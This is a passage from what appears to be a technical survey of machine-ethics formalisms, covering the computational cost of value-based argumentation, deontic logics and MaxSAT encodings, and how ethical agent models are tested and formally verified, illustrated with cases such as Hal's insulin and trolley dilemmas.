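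These classes describe the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as most experts believe, any algorithm that always solves an NP-complete problem correctly must be slow on some inputs. A hospital robot may never encounter those inputs, and small inputs may be quick to solve. Sometimes the running time grows steeply with only one part of the input, such as the number of values, and stays manageable as the rest grows. A problem classed as tractable can still be impractical to solve, because an algorithm that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as polynomial.

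### One audience or all of them

How much computation a value-based argumentation framework needs depends on whether the program knows how the audience ranks the values. If it does, Dunne and Bench-Capon note that the time needed to decide which arguments to accept grows only linearly with the number of arguments and attacks. The program first deletes the attacks that fail for this audience, which leaves no cycles of attacks. It then repeatedly accepts every argument whose attackers have all been rejected and rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks, until it has decided them all. By contrast, in Dung's original framework, deciding whether an argument belongs to some preferred extension is NP-complete.

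An adviser may not know the audience, or may want an argument that everyone will accept. Dunne and Bench-Capon prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some audience accepts an argument, and coNP-complete to decide whether all do. The obvious method is to try every ranking, and the number of rankings rises steeply:

| Values | Rankings | Time at a million rankings a second |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 3,628,800 | 4 seconds |
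| **15** | 1.3 trillion | 15 days |
| **20** | 2.4 million trillion | 77,000 years |

Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011), in *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*, call reasoning with ten values impractical. That seems too pessimistic for small frameworks on a modern computer, but Dunne notes in *Tractability in Value-based Argumentation* that some natural applications have 15 or more values.

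The proof of NP-completeness translates a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a dispute. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. For each variable x, Dunne and Bench-Capon create four arguments in a circle, where p attacks q, q attacks r, r attacks s and s attacks p. Arguments p and r promote the value "x-true", and q and s promote "x-false". An audience chooses whether x is true by ranking these two values. If it ranks x-true higher, the attacks by q and s fail and it keeps p and r, while the opposite ranking keeps q and s.

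Each clause becomes an argument that attacks a final argument, Φ. The argument p attacks the clause's argument if the clause contains x, and q attacks it if the clause contains "not x". Φ and the clause arguments share an additional value, which the audience can rank last. Φ survives only if surviving arguments defeat every clause argument, so some audience accepts Φ exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. A fast test for such an audience would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. The proof of the coNP result adds an argument that only Φ attacks and that has the same value as Φ. Every audience accepts this argument exactly when no assignment satisfies every clause.

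Dunne and Bench-Capon also ask when an argument's acceptance depends on the order of two particular values. A pair of values is *critical* for an argument if some audience that ranks the first above the second accepts it, and no audience with the opposite order does. In their version of Hal's case, life over property is critical for the argument that the insulin belongs to Carla. A lawyer might want to find such pairs because jurisdictions rank values differently. Checking whether a pair is critical is probably harder than answering either earlier question, because it requires finding one audience that accepts the argument and showing that no audience with the opposite order does.

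### Restrictions that help

Disputes with a simple pattern of attacks are computationally easy to resolve in Dung's framework, but adding values largely removes this advantage.

| Restriction | Whether some audience accepts the argument |
|---|---|
| **The attacks form a binary tree, with at most three arguments per value** | Still NP-complete |
| **At most two arguments per value, and only one attack between arguments with the same value** | Still NP-complete |
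| **Every argument has a different value** | Always yes |
| **At most two arguments per value, and two groups of arguments with attacks only between the groups** | Polynomial time |
| **The graph of attacks and shared values is close to a tree** | Linear time |

Kim and colleagues disproved Dunne's conjecture that limiting each value to two arguments would make the problem tractable. They also explain why a simple pattern of attacks doesn't help. Two arguments that share a value can affect each other even when they are far apart in the attack graph, because raising one argument's value also raises the other's. Kim and colleagues therefore use a graph that links two arguments if they share a value or if one attacks the other. If this graph is close enough to a tree, a program can work through it piece by piece.

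They also show how to build an audience without trying every ranking. In their example about a city development, arguments a and b concern sustainability, c and d the economy, and f traffic. To defend a against b, which has the same value, d must attack b, so the economy must rank above sustainability. But c attacks d, and they share a value too, so f must attack c, and traffic must rank above the economy. Nothing attacks f, so an audience that ranks traffic first, then the economy, then sustainability accepts a. With two arguments per value, some audience accepts an argument exactly when a chain like this exists. Finding the chain is easy when the arguments split into two groups as in the table, but NP-hard in general.

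Dunne instead looks at which values attack which. If these attacks form a tree, many rankings of the values have the same effect on a given argument, so a program can treat them as one. In an example with six values, it checks 16 groups rather than 720 rankings.

### The cost of the logics

Deontic logics range from tractable to *undecidable*, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer for every input. The entries in this table are not perfectly comparable because the logics are used to answer different questions.

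| Logic | Question | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Defeasible deontic logic** | Does this duty or permission follow from the facts and rules? | Polynomial time |
| **Input/output logic** | Do the norms produce this obligation? | NP-hard or coNP-hard, depending on the version |
| **Standard deontic logic** | Can these statements all be true together? | PSPACE-complete |
| **Stit logic, in a form used to build deontic stit** | Can these statements all be true together? | Undecidable |

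Defeasible logic is fast partly because its language is limited. The version that Governatori and colleagues proved to be fast allows only simple statements, their negations, and duties and permissions about them. Stit logic is undecidable, as Schwarzentruber and Semmling proved in 2014, because it describes in general what agents can bring about.

Machines often face an easier problem than the one in the PSPACE result, which concerns all possible models. A machine that already has a complete model of the possible worlds can check in linear time whether a given formula of standard deontic logic is true in one of them. Engineers need to consider all possible models when they test whether a set of norms is consistent, but they can do that before deploying the machine. However, a complete model may be enormous, since 30 independent yes-or-no facts give over a billion worlds.

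*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* limits the computation needed by restricting norms to simple statements. A program can then treat "it is obligatory to move right" as one more statement that is true or false, without analyzing its parts. Each conditional norm adds an ordinary "if … then" rule. Testing whether the statements can all be true is NP-complete, as it is in logic without any norms. Engesser and Ciabattoni conjecture that adding beliefs makes the problem PSPACE-complete.

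### From norms to MaxSAT

If every norm refers only to what the agent itself believes, Engesser and Ciabattoni can hand the choice to existing optimisation software. They translate it into *weighted partial MaxSAT*, a problem with two sorts of clause. *Hard* clauses have to be true. *Soft* clauses may be false, but each has a weight, and the software minimises the total weight of the false ones. The translation has four steps:

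1. Turn each thing the agent can decide into a true-or-false variable, and turn any limits on combining decisions into hard clauses.
2. For each norm, write down when the agent breaks it. An agent breaks an obligation when the norm exists, its condition holds and the agent doesn't do what it requires.
3. Replace everything that the agent's beliefs settle with "true" or "false", which leaves a formula about its decisions alone.
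4. Add a soft clause that says the agent doesn't break the norm, with the norm's weight.

The car believes an emergency vehicle is behind it and can't rule out a cyclist on its right. It has a duty to move right if it *can* rule out a cyclist, and a ban on moving right if it can't. Step 3 replaces "the car breaks the duty to move right" with "false", because the duty's condition doesn't hold. It replaces "the car breaks the ban on moving right" with "the car moves right". The software makes that statement false by keeping the car where it is, so the car breaks neither rule.

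With several decisions, the software has real work to do. Suppose Hal can take the insulin and can pay for it, and has three norms:

| Norm | Weight | Hal breaks it if |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the insulin if you believe you will die without it** | 100 | he doesn't take it |
| **Do not take the insulin** | 5 | he takes it |
| **Pay if you believe you have taken it** | 3 | he takes it and doesn't pay |

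Leaving the insulin carries a penalty of 100, taking it without paying 8, and taking it and paying 5, so the software picks the last. Adding a norm of weight 100 against taking the insulin if he can't rule out that Carla has no spare raises the penalty for taking it and paying to 105, so he leaves it. Because the translation is exact, the result still doesn't depend on how likely the danger is, just as under the worst-case rule.

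Step 3 fails for a norm that depends on whether a cyclist is really there, because the car's beliefs don't determine that. Engesser and Ciabattoni leave such norms for later work.

The translation to MaxSAT takes polynomial time, but solving the resulting problem is NP-hard. Whether the method is practical therefore depends on how well MaxSAT software performs on typical problems, and Engesser and Ciabattoni had not yet implemented the translation or tested it at scale. The agent also can't always check that its available decisions are consistent with the facts and norms, as the method requires, because it may not know all the facts.

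### Judging a finished plan

Finding the best plan is hard. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, show that whether judging an existing plan is easier depends on the moral principle. In their model, actions have known results, and each action and each fact has a number, which is negative if it is bad. The value of a final state is the sum of its facts' numbers. They judge plans as wholes because a utilitarian who judged each action separately would have to reject an early sacrifice that brings a greater benefit later.

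They define six principles:

- *Deontology*: The plan contains no action that is bad in itself.
- *Utilitarianism*: The agent could not have reached a better final state.
- *Do no harm*: Every bad fact in the final state would still be there if the agent left out any of the plan's actions, alone or in combination.
- *Asimov's principle*, after his first law of robotics: No other plan would have avoided any of the bad facts in the final state.
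- *No instrumental harm*: No bad fact in the final state is a means to the goal. A fact is a means if removing it from the effects of some of the actions would make the plan miss its goal.
- *Double effect*: No action is bad in itself, the goal includes something good and nothing bad, no harm is a means to the goal, and the final state has a positive value.

Lindner and colleagues apply these to two well-known cases. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a footbridge onto the track. Each survival counts 1 and each death −1, so in both cases acting totals 4 and doing nothing totals −4. Pushing someone also counts as bad in itself.

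| Principle | Diverting the trolley | Pushing the man | Cost of judging a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deontology** | Permitted | Forbidden | Linear |
| **No instrumental harm** | Permitted | Forbidden | coNP-complete |
| **Double effect** | Permitted | Forbidden | coNP-complete |
| **Do no harm** | Forbidden | Forbidden | coNP-complete |
| **Utilitarianism** | Permitted | Permitted | PSPACE-complete |
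| **Asimov's principle** | Forbidden | Forbidden | PSPACE-complete |

Asimov's principle also forbids doing nothing, so both cases become dilemmas. The do-no-harm principle always permits doing nothing, because an empty plan has no actions to leave out.

Checking a plan against deontology only requires reading through it and looking up each action. Checking it against "do no harm" is harder because several actions may bring about the same thing. If a lamp and a candle both light a room, removing either one leaves the room lit, so a test that removes one cause at a time would miss both. Removing all the causes doesn't work either. If someone presses a switch twice, removing both presses leaves the light as it was, while removing one changes it. A program may therefore have to try every combination of actions, and a plan with 30 actions has over a billion. One combination whose removal avoids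 the harm is enough to show that the plan is impermissible, and a computer can check that combination by running the shortened plan, which is why the problem is in coNP.

Lindner and colleagues use another reduction from 3-SAT to prove that it is coNP-complete. In this reduction, leaving out an action makes a variable false. In the printed construction, the action that should remove the harm when every clause is true mistakenly sets the harmful fact again. Reversing that effect fixes the proof.

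Utilitarianism and Asimov's principle also require searching through plans that nobody has proposed. A better plan may be too long to write down in polynomial space, let alone check quickly. For example, a plan that goes through every setting of 30 switches has over a billion steps.

The choice of facts affects the verdict as well as the amount of computation. Suppose Carla has a spare dose, and the model records "Hal has taken Carla's insulin" as a bad fact on which Hal's recovery depends. That fact is a means to his survival, so double effect forbids the plan. If the model instead separates "Hal has insulin" from "Carla's right is infringed", only the second fact is bad, and Hal's recovery doesn't depend on it. Double effect can then permit the same plan.

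### Whether rules are cheaper than consequences

Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, challenges the common belief, supported by the linear result, that duties are easier to compute than consequences. Reynolds defined a condition that an action must satisfy under each of three ethical positions, then analysed how long it takes to meet. Hedonism took the least time, while consequentialism and deontology belonged to equivalent complexity classes. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, report that both needed exponential time in the worst case. They regard the conflict with Lindner and colleagues as a sign that researchers still understand the subject poorly.

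The two analyses probably differ because they count different work. In Lindner and colleagues' model, someone has already labelled pushing as bad, so the program only has to read the label. If an agent has to determine whether an action satisfies a duty, the amount of computation depends on the duty. To apply "never cause a death", for example, an agent must work out what its actions cause, which takes much of the same computation that a consequentialist does.

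How much computation the golden rule needs depends on its wording. An agent that compares ten actions with 20 preferences of its own makes 200 comparisons. If it has to consider the preferences of 1,000 other people, with 20 each, it makes 200,000, and it also has to find out what they prefer. Both numbers are manageable, but a version that also requires the agent to work out how everyone would respond to everyone else's conduct can need far more computation. Rules take little computation to follow when someone else has already decided exactly which actions they forbid.

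### Missing information and other minds

Lindner and colleagues assume that the agent knows the starting state and the result of every action. Without this knowledge, the agent may need more computation even if its values stay the same. In a Markov decision process with an explicit list of states, an agent that can see the current state can find the best policy in polynomial time. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that the problem becomes PSPACE-complete if the agent sees only clues to the state, even when it acts for a limited number of steps. Its policy must then cover every series of clues it might receive, and two possible clues at each of 20 steps produce over a million series. If there is no limit on the number of steps, finding the best policy is undecidable.

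Reasoning about other agents takes more computation because their actions depend on their beliefs, including their beliefs about the first agent. One method models these beliefs to a fixed depth. If the agent considers N possible models of others at each of d levels, it has to solve roughly Nᵈ decision problems with partial observation. With four models and four levels, that is about 256 problems, each of them hard. When several agents with different information have to cooperate, finding the best joint policy is harder still.

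Agents may not need to reason so many levels deep. De Weerd and colleagues found that reasoning beyond two levels gave simulated agents little advantage in games such as rock-paper-scissors. Camerer and colleagues estimated that people in a range of experiments reasoned about one and a half levels deep on average. Bethany, who knew about the patient's allergy, needs only one level to predict which drug Alice will choose. A designer can often limit the depth safely, but should test the limit on cases where someone might deceive the agent.

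### Three algorithms in a small world

Stenseke and Balkenius measured how much time algorithms use in practice, which worst-case results don't show. They created ten situations, each with several possible actions, and gave every action a random value between −40 and +40. The agents could learn an action's value only by trying it. Each algorithm made 300 decisions, and the researchers counted every step of the program as one unit of time.

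- *ConsExplore* tries every action in a situation, then picks the best. It compares all the recorded values again each time the situation returns.
- *ConsExploit* settles for the first action it finds with a positive value.
- *ConsExploreDeo* explores like the first algorithm, then saves the best action as a rule: in this situation, do this.

ConsExploit, ConsExplore and ConsExploreDeo all approached their final average after about 100 decisions. ConsExploit was much faster than ConsExplore but reached only satisfactory results. ConsExploreDeo reached the same optimal results as ConsExplore with a twentieth of the computation. Stenseke and Balkenius take this as evidence that deontological rules can make consequentialist reasoning more efficient.

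ConsExploreDeo saves computation by storing an answer, and any program that stored its earlier result would get the same benefit, with or without a concept of duty. The approach also relies on situations recurring in exactly the same form and on the values of actions never changing. If the best action later became harmful, ConsExploreDeo would keep doing it, because it does not recheck the values once it has a rule.

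The experiment also leaves out the moral harm an agent can do while learning. Suppose three actions in a situation have values of −30, 5 and 38, and the agent tries them in that order. ConsExploit settles on 5 and never discovers 38. The other two find the best action, but all three start by doing the one worth −30. This loses only a few points in a simulation, but a medical robot can't find out which drugs are fatal by trying them all on a patient.

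### Approximations that keep a guarantee

When the exact answer takes too long to compute, programmers often use an algorithm that guarantees a result within some factor of the best. Such a guarantee may have little moral worth. In the miners' case, blocking neither shaft saves nine miners, while blocking one saves five on average but may drown all ten. An algorithm that guarantees at least half the best average result may block one, because five is more than half of nine.

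Suppose a manager has fewer carers than children, and each child's situation keeps changing whether or not anyone is watching. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that for a general version of this problem, it is PSPACE-hard even to tell whether the best achievable reward is above zero. If PSPACE is larger than P, as experts believe, no fast algorithm for the general version can guarantee any fixed share of the best reward.

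Calculating exact probabilities in a Bayesian network is NP-hard, and so is approximating them in general. One well-known approximation method is fast if the network contains no conditional probabilities close to zero. But a cautious agent needs to represent rare disasters, whose probabilities are close to zero, and a designer who rounds those probabilities up or leaves the disasters out changes the moral problem.

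A safer approach is to allow errors in one direction only. A program that checks a plan for avoidable harm can withhold approval until it has examined every combination of actions, and reject the plan if time runs out. It will reject some harmless plans, but it will never approve one that breaks the principle in its model. Sampling can work in a similar way for arguments. If a program tries 1,000 rankings and finds one under which an argument is accepted, it has proved that some audience accepts the argument, but failing to find one doesn't prove that no audience does.

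Rejecting a plan is only safe if the agent has something acceptable to do instead. Doing nothing is always acceptable under the do-no-harm principle, but it may be the worst choice under utilitarianism or Asimov's principle, and Hal would die if he did nothing. Designers therefore have to choose the fallback action as carefully as the test that rejects plans.

MaxSAT offers another kind of protection because a designer can put a few norms, such as a ban on disabling an alarm, into the hard clauses, although Engesser and Ciabattoni make all of theirs soft. If the software has to stop early, any decision it has found that satisfies the hard clauses respects the ban, even if it isn't the best decision. The software may also have established a minimum penalty for violating soft norms. If that minimum is 5 and the current decision has a penalty of 8, a better decision can lower it by at most 3.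 But if the hard norms conflict, no decision satisfies them all, and the agent faces a dilemma again.

Designers can also do the long calculations in advance, when they have weeks instead of seconds. ConsExploreDeo's rules store only an action, so they fail when the facts change. A rule can instead store the threshold at which the answer changes. With Hal's original weights, the full calculation reduces to "take the insulin if the chance that Carla has no spare is below 0.95". This rule needs only one comparison and gives the same answer as the full calculation for any probability, as long as the weights and the available actions stay the same.

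## Comparing the formalisms and checking a finished model

The rule "take the insulin if the chance that Carla has no spare is below 0.95" turns a calculation about how bad each outcome would be into a norm. Translating one formalism into another like this is a good way to compare them, because anything lost is something only the first can express.

### From values to rules and back

In Sileno and Zurek's formula, an agent's norms determine which actions are acceptable, and the agent picks the highest-scoring of these. At one extreme, a purely consequentialist agent has no constraints, so every action is acceptable in every state. At the other, a purely deontic agent has a value function of zero everywhere, so it may take any acceptable action.

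A modeller can turn a maximising agent into a rule-follower by giving it one obligation for each state, to do whatever scores highest there. Sileno and Zurek call this translation lossy. A maximiser can revise its scores when it sees how its actions turn out, while a rule-follower can only check whether its conduct followed a rule. Suppose Hal could also try a neighbour, and the expected losses are 15 for taking Carla's insulin, 40 for trying the neighbour and 100 for doing neither. The translation gives him a single duty, to take the insulin. If Carla's fridge turns out to be locked, a maximising Hal goes to the neighbour, but a rule-following Hal has a duty he can't fulfil and no second choice. The modeller could add a duty for that case, but the rules would still only rank the options, without recording how far apart their expected losses are.

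The opposite translation, from "obey every norm" to "keep violations to a minimum", hides dilemmas. When norms are constraints, an empty acceptable region shows that the agent can't obey them all. An agent that minimises violations still picks an action in that state, so nobody will notice the dilemma unless they check whether the minimum is above zero. The problem is common, since the systematic review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) found that many learning systems put their ethics into the reward or objective.

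### When weights can imitate strict priority

Suppose a duty must outrank minor harms that each have a weight of 1, and no choice involves more than twenty of them. Giving a breach of the duty any weight above 20 then leads to the same choices as strict priority. If the number of harms has no limit, no finite weight is enough, because 1,001 harms would outweigh a breach with a weight of 1,000, and the same problem arises for any larger weight.

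The steeply rising weights used in the restraining bolts imitate longer rankings in the same way and have the same limit. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) notes that the weights in earlier results for linear optimisation depend on the bounds of the problem. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calculates a sufficient weight from explicit bounds.

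Risk makes strict priority harder to imitate with a weight. Suppose one option has a probability ε of breaking the duty and causes no other harm, while another is certain to cause twenty minor harms. An agent following strict priority selects the second option however small ε is. An agent that gives the duty weight w selects it only if εw > 20, so w must exceed 20,000 when ε is one in a thousand. If ε can be arbitrarily small, no weight is large enough, even though there are never more than twenty minor harms.

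*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) traces this to the continuity axiom of classical utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey four axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of a single number. Continuity, one of the four, requires that if p is better than q and q is better than r, some gamble between p and r is exactly as good as q. The paper considers an agent for which any chance of a particular disaster, however small, makes an option worse than every safe one. Suppose r is the disaster, and p and q are both safe, with p better than q. Adding any chance of r to p makes it worse than q, so no gamble between p and r is exactly as good as q. Continuity fails, and the agent needs two numbers. It compares options first by the chance of avoiding disaster and then, if those chances are equal, by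 the expected utility when disaster is avoided.

An ordinary reward may be enough in a known, fixed environment, but a weight chosen for one set of conditions can fail in another. In a simulated dilemma about pushing and rescuing people, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) found that a weight of 0.53 guaranteed ethical behaviour from one starting state, while guaranteeing it from every state required a weight of 3.56. Vehicle motion planning has the same problem. According to *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), weights in that field depend heavily on the scenario and are easy to misread, and strict priority is the most common way to rank requirements.

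A cap on risk differs from both. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that the best policy under a cap may have to be random, which strict priority never requires. Suppose Hal's limit of a 5 per cent chance of causing a death applies to his policy as a whole. He can then toss a coin and take the insulin on heads, because taking it carries a 10 per cent chance of causing a death, and half of that is 5 per cent. His expected loss is 57.5, compared with 100 if he always leaves it. But if the coin lands heads, Carla faces the full 10 per cent risk, which the cap was supposed to rule out.

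### Tasks that no reward can express

The difficulties so far have come from risk or unlimited harm. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) identifies one that arises even in tiny worlds without either. A *Markov* reward depends only on the current step, not on what happened earlier. The paper considers three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of the courses events could take. For each, it proves that some environment has a task that no Markov reward captures.

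One of their examples requires an agent to use each of two actions in exactly one of two states. A care robot that must be fair faces a task of this form. It has a free hour in the morning and another in the afternoon, and it should spend one with Lena and one with Omar, in either order. Write m(L) for the reward for visiting Lena in the morning, a(O) for visiting Omar in the afternoon, and so on. Then

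[m(L) + a(O)] + [m(O) + a(L)] = [m(L) + a(L)] + [m(O) + a(O)].

The two fair schedules are on the left and the two unfair ones are on the right. Since the sums are equal, the fair schedules can't both score higher than both unfair ones, whatever the rewards are.

The remedy is to add a record of the morning's visit to the afternoon state and reward the robot for visiting the other patient. The result therefore shows that the state has to contain whatever fairness depends on, not that numbers can't represent fairness. This can make the state very large if the robot must remember months of visits.

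Abel and colleagues also give a fast test that constructs a suitable reward for a given environment or determines that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in worlds with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and the proportion of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A reward that works in one hospital may therefore be wrong for the next, even if the robot's task is the same.

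*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) overstates the main result when it claims that every finite environment has such a task. A single choice between two actions is a counterexample, because a reward can favour either action or neither. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions for when a Markovian reward can express tasks with several objectives, risk-sensitive tasks, and "modal" tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) cites a 2022 proof by Miura that several rewards kept separate can express strictly more than a single reward.

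### The three families side by side

Individual systems do better or worse than their family, but the usual strengths and weaknesses are these:

| | Deontic logics | Utility-based models | Argumentation models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dilemmas** | Standard logic breaks down; weaker logics keep both duties | The agent gets an answer anyway, so a dilemma is easy to miss | Rival sets of arguments survive, or no argument does |
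| **Degrees** | Only with ranked worlds or weights on norms | Built in | Only with ranked values or weights on arguments |
| **Broken duties** | Ranked worlds and input/output logic handle them | Penalties can imitate them | Someone has to supply the argument for making amends |
| **Uncertainty** | Open possibilities, usually without probabilities | Probabilities built in | Challenges to the facts, usually without probabilities |
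| **Several stakeholders** | Clashing norms need priorities | Their values need a common scale | Each can have its own arguments and ranking |
| **Explanation** | The rule that applied | A total, or a breakdown by value | The reasons, with replies to objections |

Most of the weak entries can be repaired by borrowing from another column. For example, Engesser and Ciabattoni put weights on norms, and Alcaraz uses arguments to determine when a learning agent may use an exception. Hal's case needs all three columns, because whether he should take the insulin depends on the size of a risk, what he owes afterwards depends on norms, and Carla will want to hear his reasons.

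### Do the norms fit together?

A finished model in any formalism can contain mistakes, and a sensible first check is for consistency, like the one Furbach and Schon ran on the puzzle about theft. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014) pairs this check with one for independence, which tests whether any norm already follows from the others. Such a norm is redundant or, more often, badly translated. A person needs to examine any contradiction, because it may come from the logic, as it did with Hal's debt in standard deontic logic. If someone could obey the norms in question, the logic is at fault.

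Consistent norms can still leave an agent with nothing acceptable to do. An agent can follow both "never enter a patient's room at night" and "enter any room where an alarm sounds" until an alarm sounds in a patient's room at night. The modeller therefore also has to search for reachable situations in which the agent's acceptable region is empty. The result depends on a default that Sileno and Zurek leave open. If everything not forbidden is acceptable, an empty region means that norms conflict. If only what the norms expressly permit or require is acceptable, the region is also empty in situations the norms don't cover, so the problem may be a gap in the norms.

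### Running known puzzles

The next check is to run the model on cases that people have already debated at length. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, formalized utilitarianism, deontology and the doctrine of double effect and applied them to the same two dilemmas. One is the footbridge case. In the other, a military drone is on its way to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an important factory when the launcher fires at a supply shed near civilians. The drone can block the missile, which would destroy the drone and leave the factory under threat, or carry on and destroy the launcher while the missile harms the civilians.

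| | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Push the man** | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| **Do not push** | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| **Block the missile** | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| **Destroy the launcher** | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Depends on how harms and benefits are compared |

The utilitarian verdicts on the drone depend on the assumption that people matter more than goods. Without it, the two options can't be compared under the utilitarian principle, so it yields no verdict.

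Double effect forbids the drone from blocking the missile because the drone's destruction counts as a harm and is the means of saving the civilians. Bonnemains and colleagues themselves ask whether people shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself for a human life. If the modeller recorded the loss of the drone as neutral, the principle would permit the sacrifice.

The last entry in the table depends on a technical choice. Double effect requires a plan's harms to be proportionate to its benefits, and Bonnemains and colleagues try two ways of extending this from single facts to sets of facts. In one version, every harm must be proportionate to at least one benefit. In the other, every benefit must have at least one harm that is proportionate to it. They assume that harming the civilians is proportionate to protecting the factory but not to keeping the drone intact, so destroying the launcher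 passes in the first version and fails in the second. Neither version is satisfactory. The first lets one large benefit justify any number of harms, as long as each would be proportionate on its own. In the second, an additional benefit can make a plan fail, and destroying the launcher would pass if protecting the factory were its only benefit. A verdict that depends on a choice nobody made for a moral reason is a sign that the model isn't finished.

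A model can also give the expected verdict without following the intended theory. In *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, Rautenbach and Keet (2020) give the trolley case to a railway's control system, with a track worker as the one person on the other line. A utilitarian system diverts the train because fewer people die. An egoist system, acting for the company, also diverts it, because five deaths would bring worse publicity than one. A tester can't tell the two systems apart from this case alone, and also needs one in which the smaller number of deaths would do more damage to profits.

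A surprising verdict may reveal an error in how the principle was formalized. Rautenbach and Keet's Kantian system classifies diverting the train as using the worker as a mere means, and so forbids it. But the five would be just as safe if the other track were empty, so the worker's death isn't a means to saving them. Lindner and colleagues' test for instrumental harm permits diverting the train for this reason. A Kantian ban on diverting would need a different argument.

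When a dilemma has no textbook answer, testers can ask an ethicist to decide it and compare that decision with the model's. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes this as an ethical Turing test. Duties that apply only after a breach need a further test, because a well-behaved agent may never commit the breach. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it isn't full, ought to place an order next. Testers force the agent into the state where it has broken the first duty, then check whether the second holds there.

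### Changing beliefs and values separately

Puzzles test a few fixed cases. A tester should also check whether the model connects values and information correctly, by changing one while keeping the other fixed. *Vérification formelle du respect de valeurs morales dans les SMA* (Bonnet, Mermet and Simon, 2017), a French paper on proving that software agents respect moral values, has a good example, in which three agents are arranging a meeting. C turns down a proposed date and has to give A and B a reason. Honesty requires the true reason, and respect forbids a reason that would hurt the listener. The middle column shows what C may tell A if respect comes first, as in the paper. The last column applies the same method with honesty first.

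| C's true reason | Respect first | Honesty first |
|---|---|---|
| **A date with A's wife** | Illness or the car accident | The date |
| **Illness** | Illness | Illness |
| **A runs meetings badly** | Illness or the car accident | A's bad meetings |
| **An accident in a car B lent C** | The car accident | The car accident |

The facts vary by row and the values vary by column. The order of the values affects C's answer only in the two rows where the truth would hurt A. In the illness row, both values favour the same answer, so if reversing their order changed C's answer, the model would contain a mistake.

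For Hal, raising the chance that Carla has no spare should reverse the verdict only at 0.95. Setting the weight of her life to zero should make that chance irrelevant. If a belief that ought to matter never changes the verdict, usually a rule refers to it by the wrong name or leaves it out. As in the earlier test for wishful thinking, changing Hal's values shouldn't change his estimate of the chance.

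### Proving properties of the program

*Model checking* examines every run of a model of the system to see whether a property, written in logic, always holds, whereas tests cover only the cases someone thought of. But the model may differ from the real program. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, notes that people usually rewrite an agent at least partly by hand in the checker's language, with no guarantee that the new version is right. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes how to avoid this by examining all the runs of the program itself. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends one tool that does this, Agent Java PathFinder, because it checks the agent's actual code in advance, without slowing the agent down.

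In 2016, Louise Dennis and colleagues applied model checking to ETHAN, an agent for exceptional situations. A separate planner proposes plans and lists the ethical principles each would break, and ETHAN ranks the plans by a policy for that context. They verified that ETHAN picks a plan that breaks a principle only when the alternatives are worse, as *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports. This property is more useful than "never break a principle", which no agent could satisfy in a dilemma. Researchers have formalised and verified programs for a smart home, for a robot near a person approaching a hazard, and for an unmanned aircraft, according to *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024).

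Bonnet and colleagues use a theorem prover instead. A prover needs a property that always holds, and conflicting moral rules can't all hold all the time, so they combine the rules and their ranking into three conditions:

- If the higher-ranked rule applies, the agent obeys it.
- If only the lower-ranked rule applies, the agent obeys that one.
- If both apply and some option satisfies both, the agent chooses such an option.

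In their first example, an agent controls the traffic light on a priority road. Prudence forbids green while the crossing road's light is green or orange, and urgency requires green at all times. With prudence ranked first, the conditions reduce to a property that the agent can always satisfy: its light is orange or red while the crossing road's light is green or orange, and green otherwise.

When a model checker finds a violation, it can produce the run in which the violation happens. Bonnet and colleagues point out that a failed proof in a theorem prover, by contrast, may mean that the agent breaks the property or only that the prover didn't find a proof, and no automatic method can always tell which. The developer then has to look for a counterexample or guide the prover.

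Recent work extends proofs to behaviour over time and to agents that learn. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes a logic by Priya and Rao that combines duties with time, and a method by Ghosh and Smith that checks an unmanned aircraft's conduct as its surroundings change. The paper itself proposes applying ethical verification throughout an AI system's development. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) places duties, some of them about probabilities, on an agent that otherwise maximises reward, but doesn't yet handle conflicts between norms.

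### True proofs about wrong facts

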